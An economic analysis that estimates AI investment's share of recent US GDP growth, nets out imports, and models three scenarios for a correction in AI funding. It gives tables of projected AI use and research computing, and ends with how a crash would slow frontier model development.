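Rubinton and Patro measured how much AI-related investment added to American growth for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). They counted computing and other information equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Epoch AI reports that these added about 1 percentage point to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or almost 40 per cent of the total.

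Economic growth was about 2.5 per cent a year. If AI investment had stayed level, growth would have been about 1.5 per cent. If investment had fallen by as much as it rose, growth would have been about 0.5 per cent, which is weak but not yet a recession.

This calculation overstates the direct damage, because the United States imports much of the equipment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) subtracts imports from its measure. It puts AI's contribution in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.73 percentage points of 2.1 per cent growth, after deducting 0.45 points for imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related imports nearly cancelled out AI investment in the third quarter. A collapse in orders would hit the countries that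 make the equipment as well as the United States.

American households might do more damage by spending less. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculated in August that if household wealth failed to grow in 2026, consumption would grow about 1 point more slowly and the economy about two-thirds of a point more slowly. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to stop wealth from growing. Together with the fall in investment above, the slowdown in consumption would push economic growth slightly below zero. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the recent strength of consumption to gains in share prices, so the risk is real. A banking crisis would make the downturn worse, and the Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact* warns that weaknesses in the financial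 system could turn an AI crash into one.

A recession wouldn't affect all AI customers equally. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Light users would save little by cancelling. But heavy users supply most of the developers' business revenue, and many of them depend on venture capital, so a crash that hurt the developers would also hurt these customers.

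AI use can grow even when budgets shrink. If a firm cuts its AI spending by 20 per cent while the price of a given task falls by 30 per cent, it can buy 14 per cent more tasks (0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14). Matsuoka expects national laboratories and government research programmes to keep buying computing through a slump.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start from a baseline with no financial correction. In it, businesses raise their spending on AI by 40 per cent a year and the price of a given task falls by 30 per cent a year, so their use of AI doubles annually. That is the bottom of Matsuoka's range for underlying growth. All the assumptions are illustrative.

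In a correction limited to share prices, AI shares lose half their value and stay down, but banks keep lending and the economy keeps growing. Start-ups raise less money, and developers stop expanding their research budgets.

In a **funding stop**, investors and lenders give no new money to model developers and start-ups for three years. Developers end their discounts, limit free use and shift half of their research computing to serving customers. The hyperscalers survive on profits from their other businesses.

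In a recession scenario, a large developer and many neoclouds fail, and most firms cut their budgets. Buyers of the failed companies' machines compete for the remaining customers, so prices fall.

Where a cell gives two figures, the first is for the first year and the second for each of the next two.

| Yearly change | No correction | Share prices alone | Funding stop | Recession with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
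| Free use | +25% | +15% | −35%, then +15% | −50%, then +15% |
| Start-ups' spending | +40% | +10% | −40%, then +10% | −60%, then +10% |
| Large firms' spending | +40% | +30% | +10%, then +20% | −25%, then +10% |
| Price of a given task | −30% | −30% | 0%, then −20% | −30%, then −20% |
| Research computing | +100% | +30% | −50%, then +30% | −67%, then +30% |

For businesses, use is spending divided by price. In the recession, for example, large firms' use after one year is 0.75 ÷ 0.70, or about 7 per cent above today's. The next table shows the results as an index, with today's use at 100 and figures rounded to the nearest five. The total assumes that large firms now account for 45 per cent of the use in the table, start-ups 30 per cent and free consumers 25 per cent. The total excludes people and small firms on paid plans.

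| Use after one year / three years | No correction | Share prices alone | Funding stop | Recession with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free consumers | 125 / 195 | 115 / 150 | 65 / 85 | 50 / 65 |
| Start-ups | 200 / 800 | 155 / 390 | 60 / 115 | 55 / 110 |
| Large firms | 200 / 800 | 185 / 640 | 110 / 250 | 105 / 205 |
| All three groups | 180 / 650 | 160 / 445 | 85 / 165 | 80 / 140 |
| Developers' own research | 200 / 800 | 130 / 220 | 50 / 85 | 35 / 55 |

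If share prices alone fall, use keeps growing, but more slowly, and after three years it is about two-thirds of what it would have been. Users would have trouble noticing this because they can't see how much use there would otherwise have been.

A funding stop reduces total use by about a sixth in the first year, with nearly all of the loss among start-ups and consumers who use AI for free. Use by large firms continues to grow slightly. After three years, total use is well above today's level but only about a quarter of what it would have been without the stop, and free use still hasn't recovered.

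Use follows a similar pattern in the recession, with deeper losses, and the outcome depends heavily on prices. If the surviving developers could hold prices at today's level for the first year, large firms' use would drop to 75 and the total to below 60. A crash that left many competing sellers would therefore harm users much less than one that left only two or three.

In both of the two harsher scenarios, use is limited by money rather than computing capacity, so the outcome depends heavily on who pays for it now. Today's machines, better software and chips taken from research could handle far more work than customers would be paying for.

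Optimists conclude that a correction would not much reduce use. If they mean only that use would keep rising, they are right in the first scenario. In the other two, use would not rise during the first year but would after that. If they mean that use would end up close to the level it was heading toward before the correction, they are wrong in all three. In early December the market looked most like the first scenario, although lenders were already treating neoclouds as they would in the second.

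### Slower progress in the models themselves

Research takes the largest cut in every scenario. In the funding-stop scenario, developers have 15 per cent less computing for research after three years than now, instead of eight times as much. Customers who kept their service would notice this later, as new models arrived less often and improved less. Some firms would then never automate the jobs that today's models can't do, which would slow growth in use long after funding returned.

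A funding crash wouldn't stop AI progress. Epoch AI notes that companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing. Matsuoka estimates that the cost of matching the previous generation's ability will fall from about $40 million in 2026 to about $5 million by 2030, while the cost of a new leading model will rise from $1.5 billion to at least $18 billion. A crash would therefore threaten new leading models far more than efforts to match existing ones.

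Ordinary users might notice little for several years, because cheap models would still be catching up with the best models of 2026. But cheap models improve partly by learning from the output of the leading ones. Once they had caught up, they would have no better models to learn from, and further improvement would depend on someone paying for expensive research again.
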